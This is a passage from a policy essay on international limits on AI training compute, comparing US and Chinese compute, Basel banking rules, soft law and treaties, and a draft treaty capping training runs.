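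Parrack argues that the United States can go first because it has nine times as much AI compute as China. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The laboratory could give up some of that speed and still keep pace. The margin is even larger for the country as a whole. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China (8.5 units to 0.5, where one unit is China's total).

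The drawbacks of slowing down might also be smaller than they seem. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and Parrack thinks a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. Slowing down would also give laboratories time to protect their models from spies. Without that protection, China could take much of the American lead overnight.

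This is a good argument for modest restraint and a weaker one for a long halt. It relies on chip controls continuing to work, so Washington could not easily offer to lift them in return for a Chinese cap. The advantage of a single American laboratory would also shrink if Beijing pooled several companies' chips in one project, an objection that Parrack discusses. And Scher and colleagues expect only six months from a unilateral pause.

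The history of Basel I is another reason to start with a domestic cap. American banks supported common rules partly because Congress had already forced tougher ones on them. American AI companies under a domestic cap would have the same reason to lobby for caps abroad, and their government would have something to offer in negotiations. Without a domestic cap, other countries would have little reason to believe that the United States could keep its side of a deal.

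### Soft law or a treaty

Governments find soft law easier to agree on because they give up less control and can change it if it turns out badly. It suits subjects that change quickly and coordination games, where an agreed number is often enough. A binding treaty is better suited to a prisoner's dilemma because it can give inspectors a right of entry and set penalties in advance. But a treaty is usually harder to negotiate and amend, and in the United States it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

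Several writers have proposed AI treaties. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted one whose main provision was a global ban on training above an agreed amount of compute. Scher and colleagues drafted a more detailed agreement, which the table compares with a Basel-style growth limit, using the example figures from earlier.

| | Growth limit agreed by regulators | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
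|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National agencies, by consensus | An executive council, at first only the United States and China |
| Largest permitted run | 10^27 FLOP in January 2027, then doubling every year | About 10^24 FLOP |
| Smaller runs | Free | Need approval and monitoring above about 10^22 FLOP |
| Chips | No limit on owning them | More than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, only in monitored facilities |
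| Research | Free | Ban on research that advances towards superintelligence |
| A country breaks the rules | Published criticism | Sanctions and visa bans, then disruption of its AI projects |

The draft's cap is a thousandth of the specimen's first-year cap, and it does not rise until AI developers have shown for years that they can solve alignment problems. The draft would also cover much of what a growth limit misses, including better algorithms. Governments would check the research ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for this. Their plan makes sense if the danger is as great as they believe, but a government that doubts this would see little reason to accept such intrusive controls.

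Oatley wanted governments to agree only on broad objectives for bank regulation, let each country write its own rules, and then review the results. He thought international talks were too slow for rules that go out of date quickly, and complained that Germany had held up the draft of Basel II to protect its own banks. If governments took this approach to AI, the United States might limit the share of compute spent on research while China limited the size of training runs. They could agree to this easily, but the two limits would be very hard to compare, so each side would probably suspect the other of doing less.

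A treaty can be as quick to conclude as a regulators' agreement. The United States and Russia negotiated New START, which limited their nuclear weapons, in about a year and brought it into force ten months after signing it in April 2010. Countries can also leave treaties, as the United States did in 2019 when it withdrew from the INF Treaty, another nuclear agreement with Russia. The main advantage of a treaty on compute would be that it could provide for inspections. The United States and China would probably not trust each other's regulators to report honestly on their own companies, whereas American bank supervisors usually trusted British ones to do so.

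Governments could combine a short treaty with a committee of regulators. The treaty would settle who takes part, what inspectors may see and what happens after a breach, and the committee would set the growth factor within the treaty's limits. The draft by Scher and colleagues already requires only a small number of parties to agree to a rule change, so that the rules can change quickly.

They also suggest reaching the final agreement in stages. Slaughter cites Kal Raustiala, another legal scholar, who found that regulators can often conclude formal agreements more easily once their rules have become similar. The United States and China could begin by using their new incident channel to announce training runs above a certain size, which would not require either to stop anything. Arms control has a precedent for this. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other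 before launching long-range ballistic missiles.
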